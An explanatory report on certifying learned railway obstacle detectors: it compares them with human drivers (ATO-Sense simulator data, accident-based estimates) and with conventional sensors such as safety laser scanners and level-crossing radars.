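
The regulation took its present form in 2015, when an amendment rewrote the clauses on numerical targets. *Risk evaluation*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), lists that amendment as the latest. A revision is at an early stage. ERA published its ideas in February 2025, and on 24 June 2026 the member states' rail committee discussed a draft mandate for a review of all the common safety methods. *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (2026), from the Swedish transport agency Transportstyrelsen, describes the meeting. The review is meant to make the methods simpler and clearer and to take account of technical development and digitalisation.

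Sweden wanted a narrower mandate, but the Commission kept wording that lets the agency develop additional safety methods if it finds a need for them. That wording would allow a method for learned functions. The agency still has to carry out the review and make recommendations before the Commission can change the law, so until then developers have to work with the existing clauses on reference systems.

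New requirements could also come through the technical specifications for particular equipment. Rosić and colleagues found none for on-board obstacle detectors in 2022, and in December 2025 Foreste and colleagues still listed possible new safety clauses as a next step. In Germany, a temporary working group addressed the reference driver in DIN SPEC 91516, a specification on human performance in the driving task. Tagiew and Balaji would like it to become a full standard with measured values as targets, which would give the reference driver the agreed numbers it lacks.

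### Roads, ships and aircraft

Lawmakers elsewhere have handled the comparison with a human by describing what the human can do or by setting a result that the automated system must achieve.

| Rule | Required standard | Main comparison | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | Avoid collisions that a competent and careful driver could prevent | Capability | In force since January 2021 |
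| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Safety at least at the level of a competent and careful driver | Outcome | Vote scheduled for June 2026; earliest entry into force around January 2027 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and safer roads overall | Outcome | Law since May 2024; full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |
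| Collision regulations at sea, Rule 5 | Proper lookout at all times | Capability | In force since 1977 |
| IMO code for autonomous ships | Goals for each function of the ship | Capability | Voluntary version scheduled for May 2026, mandatory version for 2032 |
| See and avoid, US flight rules | Vigilance by the pilot | Capability | In force |
| Detect and avoid, ASTM standard for small drones | Limit on the share of near collisions that remain | Outcome | Published industry standard |

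UN Regulation 157 comes closest to defining the human benchmark in numbers. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver having to watch the road. Guidance in the regulation describes a model driver, and the automated car must avoid any collision that this driver could have avoided. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The deceleration then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². From 60 km/h, this driver would need about 42 m to stop.

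The model driver always notices the other car, so it is harder to match than a real driver who is sometimes distracted. But matching it does not limit how often the automated car may fail to detect anything. The planned UN regulation on automated driving systems has a much wider scope. It still uses a competent and careful driver as the benchmark, but relies heavily on the manufacturer's safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and in-service reports.

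The UK Act requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and road safety in Great Britain should be better with them than without them. A fleet could meet the first aim but not the second, for instance if cheap automated taxis drew so many passengers from trains that the extra traffic caused more deaths than the safer driving prevented.

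At sea, Rule 5 of the international collision regulations requires every vessel to keep "a proper look-out by sight and hearing" and by all other available means. It sets no detection distance or error rate. Whether a camera and a microphone can provide sight and hearing is the kind of question Tagiew and Balaji answer for trains. Because the rule also covers other available means, a crew with a working radar must already use it when conditions call for it. An additional sensor therefore helps a ship comply, whereas on a train it can complicate the comparison with the driver. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) code for autonomous ships is more general, setting goals for functions such as navigation and leaving designers to decide how to achieve them.

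US flight rules require pilots, when the weather permits, to remain vigilant so that they can see and avoid other aircraft. A drone has no pilot on board, so developers replace this duty with "detect and avoid" equipment. For small drones, standard F3442 from the standards body ASTM sets limits on a risk ratio rather than comparing the equipment with a pilot. The ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision when the drone uses the equipment, divided by the probability when it takes no avoiding action. It may be at most 0.30 for encounters with aircraft that do not broadcast their position and 0.18 for encounters with aircraft that do.

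A similar ratio for railways would divide the number of collisions with a detector by the number that would occur if nobody kept a lookout. Drivers would score 0.72 in good visibility, where they can avoid 28% of collisions, and about 0.88 across all conditions, where they can avoid about 12%. These values should not be compared with the limits for drones, because a train cannot steer around an obstacle. But a railway could use the ratio to set an outcome target without first deciding whether a camera is like an eye. It would still need a credible estimate of how many collisions would occur with nobody looking out.

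## How well do people detect obstacles?

Using drivers as the benchmark for a detector requires knowing how well they detect obstacles. Few researchers have measured this, and their results are hard to combine because they measured different things.

### What to measure, and where the numbers come from

Tagiew and Balaji compare four measures. One is the human error probability, which is the share of attempts at a task that a person gets wrong. For a driver keeping lookout, this is the share of obstacles they miss. Railway standards already use this measure, and it is the human counterpart of a detector's probability of failure on demand. Its weakness is that it records only success or failure, so noticing a car at 600 m counts the same as noticing it at 60 m.

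The other measures record how early the driver notices the obstacle:

- Detection distance is the distance to the obstacle when the driver notices it. It is of no use for obstacles that appear suddenly, because a person who steps out 50 m ahead can't be noticed any earlier.
- Time to arrival is the time the train would take to reach the obstacle from that point. It depends heavily on the train's speed.
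- Reaction time runs from the moment the obstacle appears to the moment the driver notices it. Outside a laboratory, it is hard to establish when an obstacle first became visible.

The numbers can come from accident records, experiments or expert estimation. Tagiew and Balaji consider accident and incident records the most realistic source, but railway operators rarely publish them. The records also omit most near misses, so Cogan, Bosch and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation* that accident statistics alone cannot give a reliable picture of driver performance. Experiments record successes as well as failures, but they present far more obstacles than a driver meets in service. Expert estimation, known as human reliability analysis, needs no drivers. Analysts derive an error probability from the task and the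 conditions under which people perform it. Tagiew and Balaji rank it as the least realistic source.

In July 2025 the German standards body brought these options together in DIN SPEC 91516. According to DIN (2025), it defines terms, lists the driver's functions and describes ways to measure each of them. Its contents list includes failures per demand and per hour, the three measures of earliness, the rate of avoided accidents and sample measurements from earlier studies. But the specification expressly does not set the performance values that a driverless train would need for authorisation.

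### The ATO-Sense experiments

The largest published set of measurements comes from ATO-Sense, a project that the DZSF commissioned from the Technical University of Berlin, the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Siemens Mobility and a subsidiary of Deutsche Bahn. The researchers tested 43 qualified train drivers, 18 in a simulator in Berlin and 25 in a DLR simulator. The drivers averaged about 33 years old, and all but one were men. The Berlin group watched the track on a 32-inch monitor, while the DLR simulator had a real control panel, a projected front view and side windows.

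The obstacles were plain cubes with edges of 90 or 180 cm, roughly the heights of a child and an adult. The researchers used cubes instead of human figures to avoid traumatising the drivers. Some cubes were safety-vest orange, and others were brown, with about half as much colour contrast against the background. Each cube appeared about 800 m ahead on a straight, nearly level stretch. In the DLR simulator it stood on the track and moved aside shortly before the train arrived, while in Berlin it stood up to 3 m from the centre of the track.

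Drivers had to sound the horn as soon as they saw a cube. As Milius, Cogan and colleagues (2025) explain in the project's final report, *Funktionale Anforderungen an Sensorik und Logik einer ATO-Einheit*, the researchers told the drivers that no collision would occur and that they did not need to brake. The experiment therefore measured how quickly drivers saw a cube and excluded the time they would need to judge whether it was dangerous.

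Each driver completed three runs. One used PZB, the older German train protection system with signals beside the track, and included cubes at 40 and 100 km/h. Another used ETCS with signals displayed in the cab, at 100 and 160 km/h. In the final run, they drove on sight at up to 40 km/h with no protection system.

The public dataset contains 711 decisions. Cogan and colleagues analysed 690 of them after further cleaning. Depending on the conditions, the typical reaction time ranged from 1.1 seconds for a large orange cube at 160 km/h to 15.7 seconds for a small brown one at 40 km/h. (These are geometric means, which a few very slow reactions distort less than they would an ordinary average.) The researchers then estimated the effect of each factor with the others held constant:

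| Change in conditions | Effect on reaction time |
|---|---|
| Smallest apparent cube instead of largest | About 4.3 times as long |
| Medium apparent cube instead of largest | About 3 times as long |
| Brown instead of orange | 25% longer |
| 40 km/h instead of 100 km/h | 136% longer |
| 160 km/h instead of 100 km/h | 29% shorter |
| Driving on sight instead of with PZB | 47% shorter |
| ETCS instead of PZB | 7% shorter, not statistically significant |

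Size had the largest effect, but the simulators displayed the cubes at different scales. A real 90 cm cube at 800 m spans about 3.9 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). The small cube spanned 3.8 arcminutes on the Berlin monitor and 6.7 in the DLR simulator, so the DLR drivers saw it about 1.7 times too large. Their results therefore probably overstate how well drivers detect obstacles. *When Something Is in the Way* (Wasle, Goralzik and colleagues, 2023) reports DLR medians of 1.45 seconds for large cubes and 4.91 seconds for small ones.

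The effect of speed is easy to misread. Drivers reacted sooner at high speed, perhaps because they concentrated on the track ahead, but also because a cube grows faster in the windscreen when the train approaches it faster. Converting the Berlin reaction times for the small brown cube into the other measures gives a different picture:

| Speed | Reaction time | Distance left | Time to arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
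| 40 km/h (PZB) | 11.1 s | 677 m | 61 s |
| 100 km/h (PZB) | 7.8 s | 584 m | 21 s |
| 160 km/h (ETCS) | 4.8 s | 588 m | 13 s |

Drivers did best at 160 km/h when measured by reaction time, but at 40 km/h when measured by distance and time to arrival. A developer who chose the measure after seeing the results could therefore make the same driver easier or harder to match. The reaction times are also limited in what they show, because no cube was visible beyond 800 m. A train braking at a steady 1 m/s² from 160 km/h needs almost 1,000 m to stop, so even a driver who reacted instantly could not have stopped in time.

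Cogan and colleagues expected ETCS to slow drivers down, because it draws their eyes to the cab display. The data did not confirm this, but the comparison was weak because the ETCS and PZB runs used different routes and most drivers had little experience with ETCS. Wasle and colleagues note that the PZB route had more curves, plants and buildings, which may have distracted drivers from the track. The advantage of driving on sight is also uncertain, because that run always came last.

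Each combination of conditions had only one cube in one place, which also weakens all the comparisons. The effect of a dark hedge behind a particular cube, for example, could be mistaken for an effect of the cube's size or colour.

Wasle and colleagues found almost no correlation between years of service and reaction time among the drivers in the DLR group. They also showed videos from the simulator to 70 people who were not train drivers and asked them to press a key when a cube appeared. The laypeople's median reaction times were 1.53 seconds for large cubes and 4.33 seconds for small ones, about the same as the drivers', although the drivers also had a train to drive. The similarity still suggests that the horn task tested mainly eyesight and alertness. Drivers had little chance to use what they learn on the job, such as where on a route people tend to cross.

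### How many cubes did the drivers miss?

Reaction times show how quickly drivers react to obstacles they notice. Comparing drivers with a detector that fails in a stated share of encounters also requires knowing how often drivers miss an obstacle. Tagiew and Balaji point out that neither the project report nor the cleaned dataset gives this number.

The published counts imply that drivers missed at most 6% of the cubes. The plan was for each of the 18 drivers in Berlin to encounter 17 cubes and each of the 25 in the DLR simulator to encounter 18, which makes 756 encounters. The dataset contains 45 fewer, and the miss rate would be 6% if drivers had missed the cube in all 45. The true rate is probably much lower. Milius and colleagues attribute the 19 gaps in Berlin to faulty time stamps or technical problems. In the DLR data, each of the eight cubes on the PZB route has exactly 23 results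 from 25 drivers. This suggests that two drivers' runs were lost, since drivers would have been more likely to overlook the small brown cubes than the others.

In the online study, Milius and colleagues discarded 154 of about 1,080 results (14%) because the participant had pressed the key before the cube appeared or only after the train had passed it. The report gives no separate counts for the two errors, so the laypeople's miss rate is also unknown. Their median of 4.33 seconds covers only the cubes they noticed in time.

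Cogan and Milius (2024), in *Train Driver Visual Performance*, applied survival analysis to the 287 Berlin results. Medical researchers use this method to estimate how many patients are still alive after a given time. Here a cube "survives" for as long as the driver has not noticed it. The model gives the probability that a cube is still unnoticed after *t* seconds as

S(t) = exp[−(t/b)^1.85]

where *b* is a time in seconds that depends on the conditions. The exponent of 1.85 means that an unnoticed cube becomes more likely to be noticed with every second, as one would expect when the train is getting closer. For a large orange cube at 100 km/h under PZB, *b* is 6.32 seconds, which leaves 9.7% of cubes unnoticed after 10 seconds. For a small cube, *b* is 49% longer and 33% are still unnoticed.

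The commuter train from the first section needs about 490 m to stop from 100 km/h on dry rail, including two seconds to react. If the cube comes into view at 800 m, the driver therefore has about 11 seconds to notice it. According to the model, drivers would be too late for about 6% of large orange cubes, 14% of large brown ones, 25% of small orange ones and 39% of small brown ones. If a miss means failing to notice an obstacle in time to stop, these miss rates are far above safe.trAIn's 1% target, even though the drivers had a clear view and were expecting obstacles.

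The figures for small cubes may be too pessimistic. The model applies the same proportional effect of size in all conditions, but at 100 km/h under PZB the Berlin drivers noticed the small orange cube slightly sooner than the large one (5.8 against 6.0 seconds).

The model also cannot be used to estimate how often drivers miss an obstacle completely. Survival analysis can account for cubes that were never detected, but Cogan and Milius entered none because they treated every cube as detected. Their model therefore predicts that drivers will notice practically every cube before the train reaches it. Even if the Berlin drivers did notice all 287 cubes, that result would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 1%.

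The drivers in the simulator also had an advantage over drivers in service, because they knew that cubes would appear and met one about every four minutes. Their runs were short, while a real shift can last seven hours, and they had no radio calls or timetable checks. On the other hand, looking away had no harmful consequences in the simulator. Cogan and colleagues expect real reactions to be slower, partly because a driver must also decide whether to brake, sound the horn or do nothing.

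### Distances on real track

Field experiments avoid the problem of screens, though not that of expectation. Tagiew and Balaji collected results from several countries:

| Object | Detection distance | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Person in safety jacket, by day | Median 400 m | German field experiments |
| Passenger car, by day | Median 300 m | German field experiments |
| Person, by day | Median 240 m | German field experiments |
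| Car or person at night, with or without safety jacket | Median under 60 m | German field experiments |
| Adult-sized target in good light | Mean 323 m, range 147 to 600 m | Russian field experiments |
| Child-sized target in good light | Mean 186 m, range 106 to 320 m | Russian field experiments |
| Tree, at 50 to 70 km/h | Median 60 m, range 50 to 130 m | Japanese accident statistics |
| Fallen rock, at 20 to 120 km/h | Median 30 m, range 7 to 100 m | Japanese accident statistics |

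The commuter train needs 490 m to stop from 100 km/h, which is longer than any median or mean in the table. If the driver notices a person at 240 m and brakes, the train is still going at about 79 km/h when it reaches them. If the driver notices the person at 60 m, the train reaches them at full speed because the brakes have not yet taken effect. To stop within 240 m, the train would have to be running at just under 70 km/h, and to stop within 60 m, at about 30 km/h.

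A train driver who sees a person on the track too late to stop can still save them by sounding the horn. At 100 km/h, a train takes almost nine seconds to cover 240 m, which is usually enough time for someone who hears the horn to step off the track. The horn doesn't help the occupant of a stalled car in the same way, and it makes no difference if the obstacle is a rock.

Drivers in the Berlin simulator noticed a small brown cube from more than twice as far away as drivers in the German field experiments noticed a person. Contrast may explain part of the difference. In other German field experiments, drivers saw a 0.4 m² rectangle at 240 m when its contrast was 8%, but at more than 750 m when it was 30%. ATO-Sense defined contrast as a distance between screen colours, so there is no obvious way to compare the contrast of its cubes with these percentages.

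The Japanese distances are so short because they come from accidents, which leave out the drivers who saw the tree early and stopped. Accident reports therefore underestimate how well drivers detect obstacles, while experiments tend to overestimate it. A detector that detects a fallen tree at 100 m would do better than the accident median but might still do much worse than an attentive driver.

### Estimating the near misses from accidents

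Accident records would show how often drivers avoid a collision if we knew how many obstacles there were. Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024) found a way to estimate this in *Analysing Railway Accidents*. The figures quoted earlier, that drivers avoid 28% of collisions in good visibility and 12% overall, come from this paper. Four of the six researchers work for Futurail, a Munich company.

One method of estimating how many obstacles drivers avoid starts with conditions in which they can never stop in time. In those conditions, every obstacle leads to a collision, so the number of accidents equals the number of obstacles. If obstacles are just as common in good visibility, the drop in accidents there equals the number of obstacles that drivers avoided.

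The calculation depends on three hypotheses:

- Obstacles are equally frequent, for the same amount of train running, in good and in poor visibility.
- An accident happens only when there is an obstacle and the driver reacts too late.
- At night and in curves, drivers can never stop before the obstacle.

A large European railway operator supplied a list of 921 accidents in one region from January 2022 to January 2024. Only 611 were usable, because the others lacked a line number or a plausible location. For each accident, the researchers determined from the time and place whether it had happened at night or in a curve. They estimated the share of curves from maps of the lines and the share of night running from national traffic data. Dividing each share of accidents by the corresponding share of running gives a relative accident rate, where 1 is the average:

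| Conditions | Share of train running | Share of accidents | Relative accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, straight track | 41.6% | 33.7% | 0.81 |
| Day, curve | 26.8% | 28.6% | 1.07 |
| Night, straight track | 19.2% | 22.1% | 1.15 |
| Night, curve | 12.4% | 15.6% | 1.25 |

Only daytime running on straight track counts as good visibility. The other three conditions together have 66.3% of the accidents and 58.5% of the running, a relative rate of 1.13. The share of collisions that drivers avoid in good visibility is then

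1 − (rate in good visibility ÷ rate in poor visibility) = 1 − 0.81/1.13 ≈ 28%

Since the method assumes that drivers avoid nothing in poor visibility, the share for all conditions is 28.4% × 41.6%, or about 12%. The 95% confidence interval for the 28.4% is 15.7% to 39.8%, which accounts for sampling error in the 611 accidents but not for the possibility that the hypotheses are wrong.

The same data give a rough idea of how rare obstacles are. The region has about 700 train trips a day, and Lahneche and colleagues assume that each lasts an hour and a half, which gives one recorded accident in roughly 870 hours of train running. The simulator drivers met an obstacle more than 10,000 times as often.

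### How firm is the 28%?

Lahneche and colleagues call their hypotheses reasonable but say that they still need to be validated. Small departures from them change the result considerably:

| Assumption | Avoided in good visibility | Avoided overall |
|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 28.4% | 11.8% |
| Obstacles 20% rarer in good visibility than elsewhere | 10.5% | 3.8% |
| Obstacles 20% more common in good visibility | 40.4% | 18.6% |
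| Drivers also avoid 10% of collisions at night and in curves | 35.6% | 20.6% |
| One accident in ten was not preventable by any lookout | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The most doubtful assumption is that obstacles are equally frequent in good and poor visibility. The most common accidents in the region involved wild animals, people on the track and trees. Many wild animals are active around dusk and at night, which would make obstacles rarer in good visibility and the drivers' true contribution smaller. People and cars are out mostly by day, which would have the opposite effect. If obstacles were 28% rarer in good visibility, that would explain the entire difference in accident rates, and the data would provide no evidence that drivers avoid any collisions.

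The assumption that drivers never avoid a collision in poor visibility is too strict. The researchers counted track as curved if its radius was at most 10 km. (Their annex states the threshold the wrong way round, presumably by mistake.) A curve of 10 km radius deviates from a straight line by about 12 m over 500 m, so on open land a driver can still see along it. A train that is already slowing for a station can stop for an obstacle even at night, and people can hear a horn in the dark. Drivers therefore probably avoid more collisions than the paper estimates.

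The accident list also includes events unrelated to keeping a lookout, such as stones thrown at a train or rocks that fall onto it. It includes suicides too, where a person may step out when the train is already close. If such events are spread evenly over all train running, they dilute the measured effect of visibility and make drivers appear less useful than they are.

The accident rates are a partial check on whether drivers can ever stop at night or in a curve. If they can't, the rate should be the same in all three poor-visibility conditions. It ranges from 1.07 to 1.25, but with so few accidents the differences could be due to chance. Drivers avoid 24%, 29% or 35% of collisions in good visibility, depending on which of the three conditions is used for comparison. The broad finding that drivers fail to prevent most collisions would still hold after all these corrections, but the exact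 percentage is too uncertain to use as a target for a detector.

The 28% figure also excludes the benefit of braking late. Lahneche and colleagues point out that late braking reduces both the risk of derailment and the speed of impact.

### Why 28% avoided cannot be compared with 1% missed

A driver who avoids 28% of collisions has a collision in the other 72% of cases, while the safe.trAIn detector is supposed to fail in only 1% of encounters. These percentages refer to different sets of obstacles, so they don't show that the detector is 72 times as good as a driver.

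The 72% includes obstacles that no driver could have stopped for, such as a deer that jumps out 50 m ahead of the train. A probability of failure on demand normally leaves these out, because it counts only the occasions on which the detector had a chance to do its job. To connect the two, let *u* be the share of obstacles that no driver could have stopped for, and *p* the share of the others that the driver misses. Then

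share of collisions avoided = (1 − u) × (1 − p)

Many combinations of *u* and *p* produce the same 28.4%:

| Driver misses | Obstacles no driver could have stopped for |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 71.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 71.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 68.4% |
| 1 in 2 | 43.1% |

The accident data therefore fit equally well whether a driver misses almost no obstacles or one in ten. Deciding between the two would require knowing the share of obstacles that were unavoidable, accurate to within a few percentage points, and nobody has measured that.

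Because of this insensitivity, a railway that compared only accident rates could also easily conclude that a detector was as good as a driver when it was much worse. Suppose a driver misses one avoidable obstacle in 100, and a detector with the same range misses one in ten. The driver avoids 28.4% of all collisions and the detector 25.8%. The detector misses ten times as many avoidable obstacles, but its result is well within the confidence interval for drivers.

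*u* can also vary on the same line, depending on how far the driver or detector can see. At night, a driver may not see a person until the train is within 60 m, so the collision is unavoidable at most speeds. For a detector that can see 500 m in the dark, the same collision is avoidable, so failing to report the person counts as a miss. A developer could lower the detector's failure rate by excluding night-time encounters on the grounds that a driver would have failed as well. A valid comparison requires fixing the list of encounters first, including the visibility, the speed and the distance at which each obstacle appears, and then counting how often the train would have stopped with the driver and with the detector.

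## How is a conventional sensor shown to be safe, and can a learned detector be shown safe in the same way?

Nobody has measured precisely how often drivers miss obstacles. Conventional safety sensors are better documented, because a manufacturer must show how a type of sensor behaves before a factory or railway may rely on it. Two examples are the scanner that stops a factory machine when someone comes too close and the radar that checks that a level crossing is clear before a train may pass.

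### A laser scanner on the factory floor

The simplest factory device is the light curtain, a row of infrared beams between two posts. The machine stops when something interrupts a beam. The proof that the curtain will detect an arm is mostly geometry. Any rod wider than the beam spacing plus the width of one beam must completely block at least one beam, wherever it enters.

A safety laser scanner is a single-unit lidar that measures distances with pulses of near-infrared light, which a rotating mirror sweeps across the floor. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers these scanners in part 3 of its standard IEC 61496. The current edition of that part is *Safety of machinery* (2025).

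The demonstration begins with a test object. For a scanner that sweeps a flat plane, this is a cylinder as thick as the smallest object the scanner must detect, which may be 30 to 200 mm thick. The standard also sets a minimum reflectivity, since dark clothing returns less light. The manufacturer then specifies a detection zone where the scanner must detect the cylinder with a minimum probability, whether the cylinder is moving or still.

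Each distance measurement has a small error. If the scanner reacted only to objects it measured inside the detection zone, it would miss about half of those exactly on the edge. It therefore also reacts to objects measured within a margin beyond the edge, called the tolerance zone. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 mm, and the margin is 100 mm wide (both figures are invented). A single measurement then misses a cylinder on the edge about three times in ten million. To avoid false alarms, the scanner may react only after ten consecutive measurements detect the object. The chance that at least one of the ten misses it, which would delay the reaction, is about three in a million.

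Testers also check whether the scanner still detects the cylinder when a lamp shines at the scanner, when the background reflects strongly, when a scanner of the same design operates nearby, and when light reaches the receiver after reflecting off other surfaces.

The next step concerns faults. An annex to the standard contains a catalogue of single faults in the electronics, and the manufacturer must show by analysis or testing how the scanner responds to them. The required response depends on whether the scanner belongs to type 2 or the more demanding type 3:

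| Effect of a single fault | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner no longer detects the test object | Locks the machine off at the next periodic self-test | Locks the machine off within the normal response time |
| Detection gets worse, for example only thicker or lighter objects register | Locks at the next self-test, or within one minute if the tests run more often than that | Locks within 5 seconds |

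The limit for type 2 is one minute, up from 5 seconds in the previous edition. A type 3 scanner can check itself by measuring a reference object outside the detection zone as its mirror turns. If the power fails, the scanner's outputs switch off and the machine stops.

Finally, the manufacturer calculates how often a dangerous fault will escape the self-tests:

undetected dangerous failures per hour = dangerous failures per hour × (1 − share that self-tests detect)

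If the components fail dangerously once in a million hours and the self-tests detect 99% of these failures, the rate of undetected dangerous failures is 10⁻⁸ per hour. The IEC still recommends an independent expert review, because much depends on skilled analysis and measurement. Its drafting group considered scanners unsuitable for safety use if such a review could not establish high confidence.

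### A radar at a level crossing

A crossing detector checks for people and vehicles trapped between closed barriers. According to the trade magazine Rail Engineer, it must find small children, people who have fallen over, and anything that could damage a train, but ignore cardboard boxes, newspapers, fog, falling snow and umbrellas that nobody is holding. At more than 400 British crossings, according to the manufacturer OPTEX, a radar checks for vehicles and other large objects, while a lidar checks for trapped pedestrians and cyclists.

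Rail Engineer's *Another candidate for safer level crossings* reports that the Japanese company IHI has supplied about 3,000 crossing detectors worldwide, with certification to SIL 3 and, for Italy, to SIL 4. SIL 4, the highest grade, allows fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour.

Addabbo, Fort and colleagues (2016), in *On the safety design of radar based railway level crossing surveillance systems*, work through the demonstration for a crossing with two radars. Each radar transmits a wave whose frequency rises by *B* over a time *T*. When the echo from an object returns, the transmitter has already moved to a higher frequency, and the difference Δ*f* gives the distance:

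R = c × T × Δf / 2B

where *c* is the speed of light. The radar reports an object if the echo is stronger than a set threshold. The train's signal stays red by default. It turns green only if the radars find the crossing empty after the barriers have closed, in a scan of at most seven seconds, and two processors agree.

Addabbo and colleagues took the hardware's failure rates from a US military handbook and assumed that self-tests detect 99% of dangerous faults. Their model has three states: working, failed with the fault detected, and failed with the fault undetected. The calculated probability of reaching the undetected state within an hour was just below the SIL 4 limit.

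That result covers only equipment failures. A working radar can still miss a car, because noise may push a weak echo below the detection threshold, and some objects always reflect too weakly to reach it. Addabbo and colleagues warn that such misses can invalidate the whole result, and they criticise designers who follow the standards for hardware, software and communication but neglect how the sensor interacts with its surroundings. If one vehicle a year became trapped at a crossing (an invented figure), radars whose hardware never failed would have to miss no more than about one in 11,000 trapped vehicles to meet the SIL 4 limit.

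A sensor's design can create a blind spot. By 2020, East Japan Railway had installed a laser-based detector at more than 800 crossings. To keep grass and uneven ground from causing false alarms, the detector ignored everything below a certain height. Yao, Kitamura and colleagues (2020) explain in *Enhancement of detection functions of a 3D-laser-radar-type obstacle detection system* that it could therefore miss a person who had fallen over. They added software that keeps tracking an object that drops below the threshold, and made the threshold follow the shape of the ground. After a field test of about two years at one crossing, they reported that the new functions worked very well. An object low enough to enter the crossing below the threshold would presumably still go undetected.

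### Why one test object can stand for many

A cylinder can represent a leg because physics determines which objects are harder to detect. A thicker object intercepts more pulses, a lighter one reflects more of each pulse, and a nearer one returns more light to the receiver. If the scanner detects a thin, dark cylinder at the far edge of its zone, it should also detect a thick, pale leg closer in. Detecting an easier object does not show that the scanner can detect a harder one, so a successful test with a nine-year-old child would not cover a toddler. The inference also has exceptions, such as shiny surfaces that deflect the light away from the receiver, but engineers understand their causes and can test for them or exclude them from the permitted uses.

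The fault analysis is manageable for a similar reason. A scanner has a limited number of parts, and an engineer can use a circuit diagram to trace what happens when one fails.

A conventional sensor's task is also narrow. A factory scanner does not have to identify objects, because the zone is supposed to be empty and anything in it stops the machine. IEC 61496-3 excludes complex object classification and outdoor use. A detector at a level crossing already has a harder task because it must ignore harmless things, and every rule for ignoring something can create a blind spot, as happened with the grass in Japan.

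On open track, a detector has to ignore many more things, including bushes, platforms, signal posts, trains on the next track and cars waiting at crossings. No simple threshold for height or echo strength separates all of these from obstacles, which is a major reason for using a learned detector. Distant obstacles are also harder to detect because the light returning from a matt surface falls with the square of the distance. At 490 m, where the commuter train has to start reacting, an object returns at most one ten-thousandth of the light it would return at 4.9 m.

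### Proven in use

Engineers can also use a device's operating record to argue that it is safe. A device counts as proven in use if identical devices have run under comparable conditions for long enough without a dangerous failure, and any such failure would have been noticed.

Braband and Schäbe (2022), in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*, give a rule for how much failure-free operation is enough. If a system has made *n* decisions, all correct, the probability of a wrong decision is at most 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The rule also applies to hours of operation, so a target of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour requires 300 million hours without one. If IHI's 3,000 detectors all had the same design and ran day and night, they would need more than 11 years to accumulate those hours.

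The record would also have to be complete. If a crossing detector overlooks a car that drives off before the train arrives, nobody may ever find out. And the record would hold only for similar crossings, where vehicles get trapped about as often.

Braband and Schäbe, who work for Siemens and the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, think proof by testing or operating experience is realistic only for low grades such as SIL 1. They expect higher grades to need an analytical proof. A learned detector has a further problem, because retraining can change its response to any image. An engineer who replaces a component in a scanner can work out which functions the change affects and keep the test and operating records for the others. After retraining a network, the engineer has no comparable way to tell which of the old records still apply.

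### What carries over to a learned detector

Much of the conventional safety demonstration applies unchanged to a learned detector. Braband and Schäbe divide the safety case into the equipment and the learned function. A computer that runs a neural network has the same kinds of hardware fault as any other computer, and engineers can list these faults and calculate their rates. The software is also manageable because it only implements a relatively simple formula. However, the tools that fitted the parameters may be relevant to safety too.

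The self-tests carry over in part to a learned detector. The computer can check that its stored parameters are intact, and it can regularly process a stored image for which the correct answer is known. If either test fails, the train brakes. It should also brake if the detector stops reporting, so that a missing report is never treated as a clear track, just as the crossing signal stays red until the radars have finished their scan.

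Such tests find a broken detector, but they cannot show that a working one never learned to recognise a fallen rock. A scanner's reference object reveals more than a stored image does, because the scanner measures it with the same pulses and receiver it uses for everything else. A weak reading of the reference object therefore suggests that all other readings may be unreliable too. A network's correct answer for one stored image shows little about how it will respond to the next image.

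Test objects lose most of their value for the same reason. If the detector misses a dummy on the track, developers know that something is wrong, but if it finds the dummy, they have learned little about whether it would detect a person who is crouching or carrying a ladder. No physical law determines which obstacles a network treats as alike. Large, clear objects are usually easier to detect, but engineers can't calculate the exceptions in advance. Reflective clothing returns more light and should make a person easier to detect, yet in the American insurers' tests described earlier, it seemed to prevent some cars from detecting pedestrians.

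Braband and Schäbe propose an approach that stays within the existing standards. They compare the errors a network makes during validation to systematic faults, because similar data will probably trigger them again. In their view, a railway that puts a detector into service will probably have to tolerate some of these known errors and count them towards the permitted failure rate. For the higher SILs, they would require a model of how the data arise, from which engineers could derive the detector's failure rate, much as they already do for data transmission.

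They expect this to be easier for sensor data with a physical structure, and for learning methods that are easier to explain than neural networks. That is plausible for a lidar's distance readings, but for camera images of an open track, the model would have to describe how people, animals and debris can look in every light and position. Developers with such a description would have much less need to train a detector on examples.

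### Conventional sensors miss things too

This comparison may seem to overrate conventional sensors, since they miss objects that are thin, dark or close to the ground, and railways use them anyway. Their performance is also statistical, because the IEC standard defines the scanner's detection zone by a minimum probability of detection. The 2025 edition changed that minimum for type 2 devices.

IEC also has a technical specification, IEC TS 62998-1, for cases that the standards for particular sensors don't address. The specification, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019), covers outdoor use, combinations of several sensors, and sensors that protect people by classifying and distinguishing objects. A companion document, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), gives guidance on the algorithms involved. IEC is now turning the 2019 specification into a full standard. Voting on a draft, IEC's *Varnost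 strojev* (2026), closed in May 2026. The draft includes minimum probabilities for a sensor's decisions and limits on how often environmental interference may cause a dangerous failure. It also notes that sensors in public places may need to detect wheelchairs and walking sticks as well as people.

Safety engineers are therefore already used to detectors that are right only with a certain probability, but a learned detector's errors come from a different source. A scanner that measures the same cylinder a thousand times gets slightly different distances, and the manufacturer can determine the size of that scatter by repeating the test in a laboratory. A network with frozen parameters gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, so repeating the test adds no information. Its error rate depends on which scenes it meets, and estimating that rate requires a representative sample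 of scenes from the railway. Ten consecutive images of an overlooked track worker also show nearly the same scene, so, unlike ten noisy distance measurements, they do not give the detector ten independent chances to detect the worker.

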